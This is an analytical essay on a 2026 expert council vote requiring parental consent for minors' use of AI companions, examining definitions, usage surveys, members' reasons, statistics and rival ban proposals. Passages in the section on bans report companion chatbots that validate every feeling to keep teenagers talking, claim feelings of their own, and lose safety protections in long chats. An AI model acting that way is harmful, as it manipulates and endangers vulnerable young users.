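# The Children and Screens vote for parental consent to minors' use of AI companions

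## What the council voted on

In February 2026 the Children and Screens Evidence Council, a panel of nine researchers and clinicians in the United States, voted 7–2 that people under 18 should need a parent's permission to use AI companions. An AI companion is software built to hold an ongoing, personal conversation with its user, as a friend or partner might, rather than to carry out a single task. Replika, an app that offers each user an artificial friend, is a well-known example.

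Children and Screens' *Should Parental Permission Be Required for Minors to Use AI Companions* gives the result and a short statement from every member. The seven who voted yes wrote mainly about safety and children's limited ability to weigh the risks. The two who voted no objected to a blanket rule, one because it could lead minors to hide their use and the other because a cutoff of 18 seemed much too old. Members on both sides agreed that permission alone would not be enough to protect children.

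### The council and its procedure

Children and Screens: Institute of Digital Media and Child Development is a nonprofit in New York that supports research on how digital media affect children and shares the findings with parents and policymakers. According to its *Institute News*, it takes no money from the technology industry, and the Evidence Council launched on January 29, 2026. The council's first vote was on AI companions, and later votes have dealt with smartphones in schools and screens in pre-kindergarten classrooms.

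The members all come from the institute's National Scientific Advisory Board, and their fields include child development, psychology, neuroscience, pediatrics, public health and education. Children and Screens announced at the launch that they serve two-year terms without pay. Each member weighs the available evidence and then votes. In the words of Children and Screens' *Evidence Council*, members "independently register their professional judgment". They don't have to sign a common argument, so two members can vote the same way for quite different reasons. A published position gives the question, the vote, the main scientific considerations and the members' individual reasons. The position on companions also includes an important one-entry glossary.

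Children and Screens says that the council does not advocate specific policies or products, and in its press release on the vote it added specific laws to that list. The disclaimer is a little at odds with a question about what parents' permission *should* be needed for. Research on companions cannot settle that question by itself, because members also have to decide how much possible harm justifies putting a barrier in front of a teenager. Kris Perry, the institute's executive director, described the result as "a precautionary approach", meaning one that acts on a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it.

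The disclaimer makes more sense as a limit on how much detail the members endorsed. The seven members supported requiring parental consent below a certain age. They did not say which companies would have to ask for consent, how a company should confirm that a parent gave it, or what should happen to a company that failed to ask. A member could therefore vote yes and later oppose a particular bill without contradiction.

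### How an AI companion works

A new user of a companion app usually starts with a character. On Character.AI, which became the most popular companion platform among teenagers, users could talk to fictional figures, celebrities and anime characters or create their own. Replika markets a personal "friend" or "partner" whose appearance and personality the user can change. Nomi lets a user keep several companions, each with an invented backstory, and put them in a group chat. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, described all three in a presentation on companion platforms.

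The character's replies come from a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue a conversation plausibly. The company typically gives the model a description of the character and the user's latest messages, and the model generates a reply in that character's voice. The software can also store details from earlier chats and add them to the model's input later, so a companion can ask about last week's chemistry test when the user has not mentioned it today.

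AI companions' replies are typically warm and attentive, and the apps are available at all hours. A briefing on companions from the American Institute for Boys and Men, AIBM (2025), lists round-the-clock support without judgment, relief from loneliness, and a place to practice social skills among the hopes people attach to the technology. The risks it lists include emotional dependence and the loss of time with friends. The same features can contribute to both the benefits and the risks. For example, an app that is available at two in the morning can comfort a lonely teenager but can also keep that teenager awake.

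### Which products the definition covers

In Children and Screens' webinar *AI Companions and Kids*, Robb said that a year earlier he was not sure anybody knew what "AI companion" meant. The council's position defines the term in two slightly different ways. Its opening paragraph describes platforms that engage users in ongoing, personalized, conversational relationships rather than performing a single task. The glossary leaves out the relationship and describes software "designed to interact with users in an ongoing, conversational, and personalized way" rather than to perform a discrete task or give one-time answers.

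Replika fits either wording, but ChatGPT is harder to place. OpenAI built it as a general-purpose chatbot, and on that ground it doesn't count as an AI companion. But it also converses, it can store details about its user, and people return to the same account for months, so someone relying on the glossary could make a fair case for including it.

Both wordings classify a product by what its maker designed it for, but minors may use it differently. Suppose one 15-year-old tells ChatGPT about her day every evening, and another asks a Character.AI version of Napoleon for help with a history essay. The first is using ChatGPT much like a companion, while the second is using Character.AI as a homework aid. If ChatGPT counts as a general-purpose chatbot, only the second student needs a parent's permission.

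A rule based on use would deal with that case, but a company can learn what a conversation is for only by examining it, and the purpose can change halfway through. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), by the Irish online-safety education group Children of the Digital Age, gives the invented example of a pupil who finishes a maths exercise with a chatbot and then asks the same chatbot why a friend has stopped speaking to them. Internet Matters' *Me, myself & AI* (2025), a British report on children's use of chatbots, found that children do ask them for advice, tell them about their daily lives and seek friendship from them, especially children with special educational needs or health conditions.

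Marketing is a third possible test, though companies' labels overlap too. In June 2026, the engineering association IEEE published a recommended practice on general-purpose AI that imitates empathy to build a relationship with the user. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* explains that the practice covers products sold as companions, personal AIs, assistants, co-pilots and agents. Virginia's legislative commission on technology (JCOTS) also treated companionship as part of a wider subject. Its *AI Chatbots* (2026), on companionship and minors, supplements an earlier study of chatbots in general.

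The result of the vote is fairly clear for Replika but offers legislators very little guidance on ChatGPT. A definition limited to dedicated companion apps may also cover a shrinking part of what minors use for company, although nobody has measured this directly. Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, three months before the council voted, after lawsuits linked its characters to teenagers' suicides. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

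### Consent, parental controls and age assurance

Parental consent, which the council calls parental permission, means that a minor may not start using a service until a parent agrees. Parental controls are settings that let a parent limit or monitor a child's use. They differ from consent because a child can start using the service without a parent setting them up or agreeing to anything. Age assurance is any method of estimating or checking a user's age, and it does not involve a parent.

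A consent rule depends on age assurance. A service that cannot tell a 15-year-old from a 25-year-old cannot determine when parental consent is required, and it must also establish that the adult who agrees is the child's parent. Opinion polls can blur the distinction between age checks and parental consent. Common Sense Media's *Adults Overwhelmingly Believe Children Need Age-Based Online Protections* (2026), a survey published the same month as the vote, found that more than half of respondents supported age verification for AI, including companions. But a person can support age checks while wanting either a total ban for minors or no role for parents.

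### How many minors use chatbots and companions

Chatbot use in general is now common among teenagers. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, found that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots. Pew also reported in February 2026 that about one in five Americans aged 13 to 17 gets news from them, according to Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026). The same article reports that in Ireland, 55% of 8- to 12-year-olds and 76% of 12- to 15-year-olds surveyed by the charity CyberSafeKids had used a chatbot.

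The British figures are the most useful here because they distinguish companionship from other uses of chatbots. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. Children of the Digital Age reports that 81% of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the 81% figure for ages 11 to 17 instead, and adds that 35% of the children who use chatbots do so daily. Of the children who had used chatbots, 53% used them for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. If the 81% figure covers ages 8 to 17, that 9% is about 7% of British children of those ages who are online.

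Other surveys have found far higher numbers for companionship. In November 2026 Gallup published a study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Many respondents were adults, so the 33% is not a rate for minors. Two months earlier, the Christian youth organization Young Life found that more than a third of the adolescents and young adults it surveyed in 11 countries said they had an AI companion (Crossmap News, 2026, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*). In 2025 Common Sense Media found that 72% of US teenagers had used AI companions, which is the highest of these figures and probably the most quoted.

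The 9% and 72% figures probably measure different behaviors. Some of the gap comes from age and country, since Ofcom's sample includes eight-year-olds and Common Sense Media's covers American teenagers. But the questions also differ. A teenager who once tried a Character.AI character out of curiosity could truthfully answer in one survey that he has used a companion and in another that he does not use chatbots for company.

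State attorneys general who oppose the sale of Character.AI's user data in its bankruptcy say the data cover more than 21 million American accounts, of which 2.1 million belong to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The number of children could be lower, if some opened several accounts, or higher, if some gave a false age.

*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, shows how much a count can depend on the definition used. To find how many of 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection concerned mental health, the researchers used a language model to score each one from 0 to 2 on four things: how central mental health was, how far the user was seeking help, whether the conversation contained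 clinical terms, and how severe the distress was. The narrow count, which required an identifiable real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, yielded 1,317 conversations, or 0.21%. The broad count, which included any conversation that touched on mental health even peripherally, yielded 30,394, or 4.90%, about 23 times as many.

The exact percentages are uncertain. When the researchers compared the model's labels with human judgments on 370 conversations, a third of those it had flagged were false alarms. It also wrongly flagged about 5% of the unrelated conversations, and if that rate held across the whole collection, these errors alone could produce a figure close to the broad estimate. The study is also limited as evidence about minors' use of AI companions, because it counted talk about mental health, which only partly overlaps with companionship. McBain and colleagues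 present it as a study of adolescents, but they describe no step that selected adolescent users.

Its lesson about definitions still applies, and McBain and colleagues draw it themselves. They compare Common Sense Media's 72% with an AI developer's estimate that 0.01% of messages in a week show possible signs of a psychosis or mania emergency, and suggest that the two figures may measure different things. They recommend that future studies separately report crises, clinical help-seeking, and broad emotional or interpersonal conversation. Most of what the council had in mind would fall into the last category, where McBain and colleagues also place the concern about emotional dependence.

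## How the nine members voted, and how much nine votes show

Each member explained the vote in a short signed statement, and Children and Screens published all nine. The table paraphrases them.

| Member | Field | Vote | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naomi Baron, American University | Linguistics | Yes | Companions are common and too often dangerous. Most young people finish high school and take on more decisions at about 18. |
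| Kelly Brownell, Duke University | Psychology and public policy | Yes | Companies have not protected young users well enough. Consent must not excuse inaction by companies and governments. |
| Dimitri Christakis, University of Washington and Children and Screens | Pediatrics | Yes | There is little research but ample reason for concern, and parents already sign forms for school field trips. |
| Lauren Hale, Stony Brook University | Public health and sleep | Yes | Parents should know which platforms their children use, and asking for consent will lead to healthy conversation. |
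| Colleen Kraft, University of Southern California | Pediatrics | Yes | Consent is a safety mechanism and gives parent and child a reason to discuss why the child wants a companion. |
| Marc Potenza, Yale University | Addiction psychiatry | Yes | Researchers understand little about the effects, and some reports link companions to teenagers' suicides, so caution is justified. |
| Paul Weigle, UConn School of Medicine | Child psychiatry | Yes | Companions may cause serious psychological harm, and minors cannot weigh that against the benefits. |
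| Desmond Patton, University of Pennsylvania | Social work | No | A blanket rule can replace conversation, encourage secrecy and harm marginalized young people who need privacy. |
| Ellen Wartella, Northwestern University | Communication and psychology | No | Eighteen is much too old. Perhaps 12 or 13 would be right. |

Most of the members built their careers on subjects older than AI companions. According to the biographies in Children and Screens' *National Scientific Advisory Board*, Hale studies sleep, Potenza directs addiction research at Yale, and Brownell has advised governments on obesity and food policy. Patton studies the links between social media and gang violence, and Wartella helped lead a national study of television violence in the 1990s. They judged a new product mostly from what they knew about children and earlier media. That is reasonable when few studies of the product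 exist, but their votes are therefore more like informed forecasts than summaries of research.

### The majority's argument

None of the seven wrote out a full argument for consent. Taken together, though, their statements contain one with five premises:

1. AI companions could seriously harm some minors.
2. Researchers know too little to say how often this happens, or to whom.
3. Minors cannot reliably weigh the risks against the benefits.
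4. Companies' safeguards are too weak to protect minors.
5. Asking for consent informs the parent and starts a conversation.

The conclusion is that a minor should need a parent's consent.

Weigle described the possible harm in the most detail. His list includes lost sleep, less time with other people, dangerous advice, sexual content, distorted beliefs about relationships, and "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Potenza mentioned the reports of suicides. The deaths were real and terrible, but the reports cannot be used to estimate how often companions cause harm.

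Christakis called the research "minimal". That alone doesn't favor requiring consent, because little is known about the benefits either. Weigle named enjoyment, learning and virtual support as possible benefits, but nobody on the council claimed to know how large they are. Potenza used the precautionary principle, the idea behind Perry's phrase "a precautionary approach", to justify a rule despite the uncertainty.

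The precautionary principle has weaker and stronger versions. Probably the best known is in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Someone who accepts that version still has to ask whether a measure would reduce the harm and what it would cost.

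A consent rule would reduce harm when parents refuse, set limits or keep a closer eye on the child. It would also deprive some minors of the benefits of companions, because their parents say no or they would rather not ask, and it could cause extra harm to those who use companions in secret. If these drawbacks are small, the rule could be worth having even if companions are only mildly dangerous. But it will do little good, however dangerous companions are, if most of the teenagers it blocks give a false age. The precautionary principle addresses uncertainty about the danger, not whether consent would work, and the majority wrote almost nothing about that apart from Hale's and Kraft's remarks about conversation.

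The majority's case is stronger on reversibility. A consent rule leaves companions available to families that want them, and legislators could repeal it if later research is reassuring. A teenager who has to wait until 18 loses something, though usually not something irreplaceable. When a restriction is mild and reversible and the possible harm is permanent, as suicide is, it makes sense to act on weaker evidence than usual. This is the best argument for voting yes, and it would still hold if several of the harms on Weigle's list turned out to be rare.

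Public health specialists often reason this way. In its response to a 2026 government consultation on children's online lives, the Faculty of Public Health, a British professional body, applied precautionary principles where evidence was still emerging. Ambrose (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, instead warned policymakers against moral panic in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Ambrose urged them to aim safeguards at documented harms without cutting children off from useful tools. This approach would avoid some needless restrictions, but policymakers who wait for documented harms can act only after some children have been hurt.

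The third premise is that minors cannot weigh the risks. Weigle wrote that minors need their parents to make an informed decision about whether they can use a companion safely. If researchers understand so little about companions, it is hard to see how parents could be well informed about them either. But parents do know their own child. A father who has noticed that his daughter no longer sees her friends has information that neither the company nor any researcher has. Consent therefore makes more sense where the danger depends on the particular child than where it lies in the product, as with a companion that would give any user dangerous advice.

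For the same reason, weak safeguards are an awkward argument for consent. A parent's agreement doesn't make an unsafe companion any safer. In a guide for parents, the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry warned that companies' protections are not foolproof. It concluded that companions are not safe for children and that parents should strongly consider restricting or removing access. (Weigle co-chairs the academy's media committee, so the guide may not be an entirely independent opinion.) If the academy is right, that is a reason to keep children off companions or to make companies build better ones. Brownell seems to have recognized this problem, since he called consent "one positive step" and warned against using it to justify inaction by companies and governments.

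The premise about conversation assumes that consent informs parents and that parents then talk with their children. A consent rule that works does the first almost by definition, but it may not lead to the second. Kraft imagined a discussion of why the child wants a companion, such as whether it is for coaching or cognitive behavioral therapy, or whether the child really needs a friend or a therapist. But a parent can also approve the request without discussing it. Hale predicted that consent will lead to healthy conversation, and Patton predicted that a blanket rule can replace it. Neither cited a study.

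### The comparison with field trips

Christakis pointed out that parents already sign consent forms for school field trips, which he thought "likely carry less risk" than AI companions. In its press release, Children and Screens quoted him more strongly, as saying that parents sign forms for activities that carry "far less risk", without the "likely". He may well have made the point twice in different words. The milder version fits better with his remark about minimal research, because it is difficult to be sure that one risk is far smaller than another when nobody has measured the second.

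Neither version includes a figure. A proper comparison would need both risks in the same units, such as serious injuries per 100,000 hours, and harm from companions is hard to measure that way. An accident on a field trip is obvious the same day, but emotional dependence may develop over months. It may also be impossible to tell whether the companion caused the dependence or an already unhappy teenager turned to the companion for comfort.

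Even if Christakis is right about the risks, his conclusion doesn't follow directly, because whether an activity needs a consent form doesn't depend only on how dangerous it is. Schools ask for a signature because a trip takes children away from where their parents expect them to be, the staff need medical details and emergency contacts, and the school wants some protection if something goes wrong. A visit to a very safe museum therefore needs a form, while children ride bicycles and swim in friends' pools without one.

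The comparison works better as an argument about burden. Signing a form takes a parent a few seconds, and hardly anyone regards a field-trip form as an attack on a child's freedom. If people accept parental consent for a museum visit, it is not outrageous to ask for it for software that a 12-year-old may talk to every night.

A field-trip form, however, lists a date, a destination and a responsible adult, while consent to a companion covers months of private conversation that nobody can describe in advance. A teacher usually knows whose signature to expect, but a company in another state does not. A teenager whose parent refuses a companion can try another app, whereas a pupil without a form stays behind at school. Parents also sign most field-trip forms with little discussion, so the forms are a poor model for the conversations that Hale and Kraft hope consent will prompt.

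### Why Patton and Wartella voted no

The two dissenters had different objections. Patton wrote that a blanket rule can replace the conversations parents should be having about AI, trust, privacy and attachment, and that cutting off access often leads to secrecy. He was also concerned about marginalized young people who may need a private first step before discussing something delicate, such as coming out. He would prefer "an opt-in model after a parent-child conversation", with strong safeguards on by default.

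Patton did not say who would opt in. If the parent does, his model is fairly close to the consent rule he voted against, with a conversation added. If the minor does, the parent loses the veto, which is a large difference from the majority's position. The second reading fits his concern about privacy better, but a 15-year-old who is afraid to ask his parents for permission may be just as afraid of the conversation Patton wants first. A defender of his model could answer that the conversation might be about AI in general, so the boy would not have to reveal what he wants to discuss with the companion.

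In her three-sentence statement, Wartella doesn't mention secrecy, marginalized groups or default safeguards. She thinks that most young people are quite independent by 18, and that 12 or 13 is a more common age in other debates about media. Nothing in the statement suggests that she objects to parental consent for a nine-year-old.

If the council had voted instead on consent for children under 13, the result would probably have been 8–1 in favor, though 9–0 is possible. The seven members who supported consent up to 18 already supported it for younger children. Wartella would probably have joined them, since her suggestion of 12 or 13 implies that parents should have a say below about that age. Patton's vote is harder to predict. His example of coming out mostly concerns teenagers, and the council's summary of the dissents allows that permission might be appropriate for younger users, but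 a consent rule could replace conversation at any age.

On that reading, the disagreement is about teenagers from 13 to 17. Some members of the majority may also have had doubts about the older ones that the count doesn't show, because the question covered all minors together. A member could be certain about 10-year-olds, only half persuaded about 17-year-olds, and still vote yes. Of the seven, only Baron gave a reason for choosing 18 in particular, which was that most people finish high school around then. Brain research will not supply an exact age either, because individuals vary too much. TechRadar's *Brain experts tell the UK government there's very little scientific evidence* reports that the neuroscientist Sarah-Jayne Blakemore made that point about phones and social media.

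### Seven out of nine

Seven of nine is 78%, and this figure is exact for the council because all nine members voted. The press release goes further and attributes the view to "a strong majority of leading child development and mental health experts", which encourages readers to treat the nine as a sample of a much larger group.

Suppose they were a random sample. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. The simplest formula behaves badly with so few people. Here it gives a range from 51% to 105%, and support cannot exceed 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With p = 7/9, n = 9 and z = 1.96, its two parts are:

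center = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.695

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.242

The interval therefore runs from about 45% to 94%, so support among experts could be anywhere from slightly under half to nearly unanimous. If 70 of 90 randomly chosen experts had voted yes, also 78%, the interval would be much narrower, from 68% to 85%.

If experts were evenly split, nine of them picked at random would still divide at least 7–2, in one direction or the other, about 18% of the time. The council's vote is some evidence that most experts favor consent, but it would be a weak basis for saying so with confidence even if the institute had chosen the members at random.

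### Who the nine are

The institute drew the nine council members from its own advisory board rather than at random. The board's members help plan the institute's conferences and evaluate research proposals for it to fund. People who give their time to an institute concerned with digital media and children may be more worried about the subject than the average researcher, and they may also know more about it. The Wilson interval of 45% to 94% does not account for this selection, so the true uncertainty about experts in general is larger.

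A different panel might well have voted differently. The British government's expert panel on growing up online includes Pete Etchells, who wrote an article arguing that people are not addicted to their phones, and Netta Weinstein, who co-wrote an experimental study of how the framing of technology restrictions affects what adolescents conceal. That subject is very close to the point on which Hale and Patton disagree. Researchers have had far longer to study social media than AI companions, yet Holly Bear, a psychiatry researcher at Oxford, called the evidence linking social media to young people's mental health mixed and largely correlational in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to speculation of a ban on social media for under-16s*.

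But outside experts are not all skeptics. Newport's *An Important New Study on Phones and Kids* describes a survey in which experts judged separate claims about smartphones, social media and children. Almost every major claim won majority support, and many won more than 90%. So there is no particular reason to think a broader panel would have rejected parental consent for AI companions. The way the panel was selected makes the level of support uncertain, but it doesn't show that support is lower than 78%.

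Of the nine voters, Christakis has the closest connection to the institute. The institute lists him as staff, as its first chief science officer, and an undated list of its advisory board includes the other eight voters but not him. His profile on its website discloses payment for that role and for work as an expert witness in social media litigation, as well as an honorarium for co-editing the institute's handbook. The published position mentions his affiliation with the institute but not the litigation work, and the press release describes him only as a pediatrician and council member. Patton, who voted the other way, has advised Twitter and Spotify, according to his biography on the advisory board list.

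None of this shows that anyone voted against their own judgment, and the majority would still be 6–2 without Christakis. Readers would still benefit from seeing every member's interests next to the vote. The *Register of interests for the members of the Expert Panel* (2026) lists the interests of each member of the British panel under the same headings, including details such as Etchells's royalties from two books.

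The council disclaims advocacy, but it is part of an institute that has backed legislation. In May 2024, Children and Screens announced that it had joined a letter to a US House committee supporting a specific bill on platform accountability. The institute's advice to parents also went further than the council's vote on companions. One month after that vote, it published a tip sheet, *AI Social Companions and Youth*, with a section headed "Consider Prohibiting AI Companion Use By Youth".

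Despite the disclaimer, a legislator who wants to pass a consent bill can now quote seven experts in its favor. Their training gives them authority on the facts, since a pediatrician knows more than most people about adolescent depression. But parents and teenagers have as much right as a pediatrician to decide how much inconvenience and lost privacy is worth accepting to prevent some cases.

### The yes-or-no format

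To vote yes, a member had to think that the danger was serious enough, that parents were the right people to decide, that 18 was an acceptable age and that the rule's side effects were tolerable. Wartella apparently objected only to the age, but her vote counts the same as a rejection of the whole idea. The count also doesn't show how strongly anyone felt. Baron wrote of "drastic measures" and Potenza of precaution, but no member rated their confidence.

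The position has no reference list either. In the launch announcement from Children and Screens, Kris Perry promised that the council would help people tell strong evidence from mixed evidence and see which questions need more research. For companions, readers have to work this out from the members' remarks. In October 2026, eight months after the vote, Children and Screens published *Chatbots, AI Companions, and Youth*, a two-page research summary with references. It is useful, but it doesn't show what the members had read when they voted.

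One example of a documented review comes from the Early Years Screen Time Advisory Group, a British group that advised on screen use by children under five. Its *EYSTAG methodology* reports that one named reviewer searched PubMed, a database of medical research, on January 22, 2026, found 632 items, and kept 69 as potentially relevant after screening titles and abstracts. The group also published its exclusion rules, so another researcher could repeat the search or object to it. A similar search on AI companions might have found very little, but publishing that result would have shown readers how far the nine voting members were relying on general knowledge of children.

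The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, deals with some of the format's other problems. An organizer sends a panel of experts a list of separate statements. The members rate each one anonymously, often on a scale from 1 to 9, and explain their ratings. The organizer then sends back the spread of ratings and the reasons, and the members rate the statements again. After two or three rounds, the organizer reports which statements reached a level of agreement set in advance, often between 70% and 80%.

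A Delphi panel on companions could have rated statements such as these:

- Regular use makes emotional dependence more likely in some minors.
- Most 16-year-olds can judge the risks of a companion for themselves.
- Having to ask a parent makes an honest conversation more likely.

It could also have asked each member to name an age, and reported the median and the range. Wartella's answer would then have shown that she wants a lower age. The third statement would have been especially useful, because Hale and Patton would have had to read each other's reasons and decide whether to change their ratings. In the council's position, the two predictions are only printed on the same page.

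A Delphi process would still have polled only nine people from one board, and seven out of nine would have met many Delphi studies' definition of consensus. The rounds can take months. Companions were spreading quickly among children, and a fast, rough answer in February may have been more useful to parents than a careful one in the fall. The feedback can also push members toward the middle of the group, so that some of the final agreement is only conformity.

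The council can also fairly reply that its format is more open than a bare consensus statement. When a committee negotiates a common text, readers usually see only the final wording, not who objected or why. Here they know that Patton voted no, and they can read his reasons and argue with them. They can also check the institute's summaries against the signed statements. That comparison shows that Christakis's remark grew stronger in the press release. It also shows that the press release presents "graduated access" (rules that loosen in steps as a child gets older) as an alternative the dissenters emphasized, although neither dissenter's published statement mentions it. Delphi's anonymity protects members from pressure but gives up this kind of accountability.

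### The council's later votes

The council has since published three more votes, all on phones and other screens.

| Question | Result | Outside the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Should minors need a parent's consent to use AI companions? | 7–2 yes | Patton, Wartella |
| Should schools ban smartphones for the whole school day? | 7–2 yes | Kraft, Patton |
| Should pre-kindergarten classrooms be free of screens? | 7–2 yes | Patton, Potenza |
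| Should children keep phones and tablets in their bedrooms overnight? | 8–0 no | Baron (abstained) |

The names of the dissenters on school phones and pre-kindergarten are inferred from the order and wording of the members' statements. If the inference is right, the council does not vote as a bloc, since five members have departed from the majority at least once. Patton did so three times, joining the majority only on bedrooms. Brownell, Christakis, Hale and Weigle chose the more restrictive answer all four times. That may be because all four restrictions are good ideas, or because these members tend to favor restriction. Four votes cannot show which explanation is right, partly because the council has yet to publish a vote on a question where the research clearly favors more access.

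The school phone vote shows how much a yes-or-no format can exaggerate disagreement. In the statements Children and Screens published, Potenza supported a ban "with specific exceptions" and called for more testing. Kraft wrote that early evidence suggests academic gains, and that an effective ban should account for students' ages and differences between rural and urban schools. Those positions are very close, yet Potenza apparently voted yes and Kraft no. On a scale from 1 to 9, they would probably have been a point or two apart.

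Baron made the same complaint about the bedroom question. In Children and Screens' *Experts Vote 8-0 Against Phones and Tablets in Children’s Bedrooms Overnight*, she explained that a categorical answer ignores differences between children and between uses, such as scrolling through bad news at midnight and reading a novel in bed. She added that schools have to make blanket choices for whole groups, while families can negotiate. Her argument applies at least as well to companions, where a blanket rule would cover both a lonely 10-year-old and a 17-year-old practicing for a job interview. She still voted yes on the companion question, perhaps because she thought companions more dangerous than phones in bedrooms.

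The later votes also weaken the claim of openness a little, because Wartella gave no reason for her vote in any of the three. She voted with the majority each time, so every dissent was still explained, but including an unexplained vote makes the count more like an ordinary poll.

The evidence behind the four results varies widely, even between companions and pre-kindergarten screens, which both had 7–2 votes. On bedrooms, Christakis wrote that as little as ten extra minutes of sleep improves teenagers' mental health, and Kraft cited a finding that an hour of exposure to blue light shifts preschoolers' body clocks by about 56 minutes. On pre-kindergarten, in the statements published by Children and Screens, Kraft described the educational and health literature as overwhelmingly in favor of limiting screen time. None of the nine statements on companions contains a measured effect, and Christakis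 said there was hardly any research.

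## Two proposals not on the ballot: a ban for minors, and safeguards without consent

The council's members could vote only for or against parental consent, but others who reject it have proposed opposing alternatives. Common Sense Media and some legal scholars want to keep companions away from everyone under 18, even if a parent consents. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) wants minors to keep their access, with better tools for parents and specific duties for companies.

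### The case for a ban

Common Sense Media has opposed minors' use of companions since April 2025, when it tested Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and similar platforms with specialists from Stanford's medical school. It concluded in *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) that nobody under 18 should use them. Later that year, it said in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* that it was backing legislation "to ban these products for minors".

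Robbie Torney, its senior director for AI programs, made the case to a Senate subcommittee that September. "This is not a problem we can solve with minor tweaks," he wrote in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025). His main reason is that the danger comes from the business model. Companies design companions to keep people talking, so the characters validate every feeling, ask follow-up questions and claim to have feelings of their own. But the safe response to a distressed teenager is often to end the conversation and send her to a person who can help.

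Torney also argued that the usual safeguards fail when they matter most. Crisis features often respond only to an explicit statement, but a teenager in trouble may only hint. Protections also weaken as a chat gets longer, which Torney said happens because the conversation pushes the safety instructions out of the model's working memory. That explanation may be too simple, because developers can keep the instructions in place however long the chat runs. But the weakening does occur, as OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025.

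His definition of a companion is much wider than the council's. It includes ChatGPT whenever someone uses it for emotional support, so his limits would apply to a 15-year-old who tells ChatGPT about her day. His proposal was a little softer than a ban. He wanted companies to check ages and "limit access" for users under 18. He also wanted Congress to make companies liable for harm, require safety testing and leave the states free to pass their own laws.

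Torney never mentions parental consent in his testimony, but one of his comparisons suggests why it would not satisfy him. He pointed out that nobody would let a drug company market untested drugs to minors. Parents can't buy their child an unapproved drug by signing a consent form, and that rule doesn't imply that they have poor judgment. If companions are dangerous in the same way, parental consent should not determine whether minors can use them.

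Common Sense Media still rates the main companion platforms "Unacceptable" for minors, but it has been more flexible in its political work. In January 2026 it announced that it had partnered with OpenAI on a measure about young people and AI. Two months later it endorsed a California bill that, according to the group's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026), "sets a baseline of responsibility". The statement doesn't mention a ban.

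In October the organization also took a hard line on a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens in August, with alerts to parents about dangerous chats. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by Common Sense Media's research arm, rated it an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it had a safe version for them. OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). Common Sense Media therefore seems to think that minors should stay away until the products improve, and that weaker laws are worth having in the meantime.

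### Why supporters of a ban think consent is too weak

In *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University and a visiting fellow at the Brookings Institution, makes the most direct case against relying on consent. She points out that some minors would still use companions under a consent rule. She adds that minors routinely get around parental control tools, that companies have little incentive to enforce them, and that verifying consent online has inherent limits.

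Bernstein raised another problem at a Brookings event in May 2026. She expected that "some parents very pressured by their kids will end up consenting", according to the transcript, Brookings' *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026). Those parents may also have little idea what they are agreeing to. Other people can see a teenager on social media, and one of them may eventually tell the parents, but nobody else sees a conversation with a companion. Bernstein said that some parents whose children died had been watching closely and still could not find out what was happening.

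Consent could also move the blame from the company to the family. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, said at the same event that companies' disclaimers already push responsibility onto users and make lawsuits hard to win. Similarly, if a child came to harm, the company's lawyers could say that a parent had read the warnings and agreed. Neither Gerke nor Bernstein described such a case, but the possibility could give a company a reason to prefer a consent rule to a ban.

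Near the end, the moderator asked each of the three panelists for the one rule they would impose by the next morning. Darrell West of Brookings chose age verification with a minimum age between 16 and 18, and Gerke and Bernstein both chose a ban for minors. Nobody on the panel argued for parental consent, so the objections to it went unanswered.

Defenders of consent have fairly good answers. Legislators can specify that a parent's consent doesn't waive any claim against the company or reduce its duties, which would address much of the worry about blame. Brownell's statement in the council's position already points that way. A mother who gives in under pressure at least knows that her son has an AI companion, which she might not know today.

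Bernstein also treats evasion as a bigger problem for consent than for bans. She objects that minors will get around consent requirements. When critics say the same about age limits, she replies that the goal is not to make evasion impossible, and that a company that fails to check ages has broken the law whether or not a particular teenager gets in. That is reasonable, but it applies equally to a company that fails to check consent.

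The best reply, I think, comes from what children do under bans on social media.

Some minors persuade their parents to open an account for them, according to ITIF's *Comments to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation, & Technology* (2026). If families did the same under a ban on companions, the parents would still be consenting, but unofficially. The company would assume the child was an adult and not apply any protections it has for minors. A consent rule gives the same family a lawful way to get the teenage version. This helps only if that version is safer, which Common Sense Media's tests give some reason to doubt.

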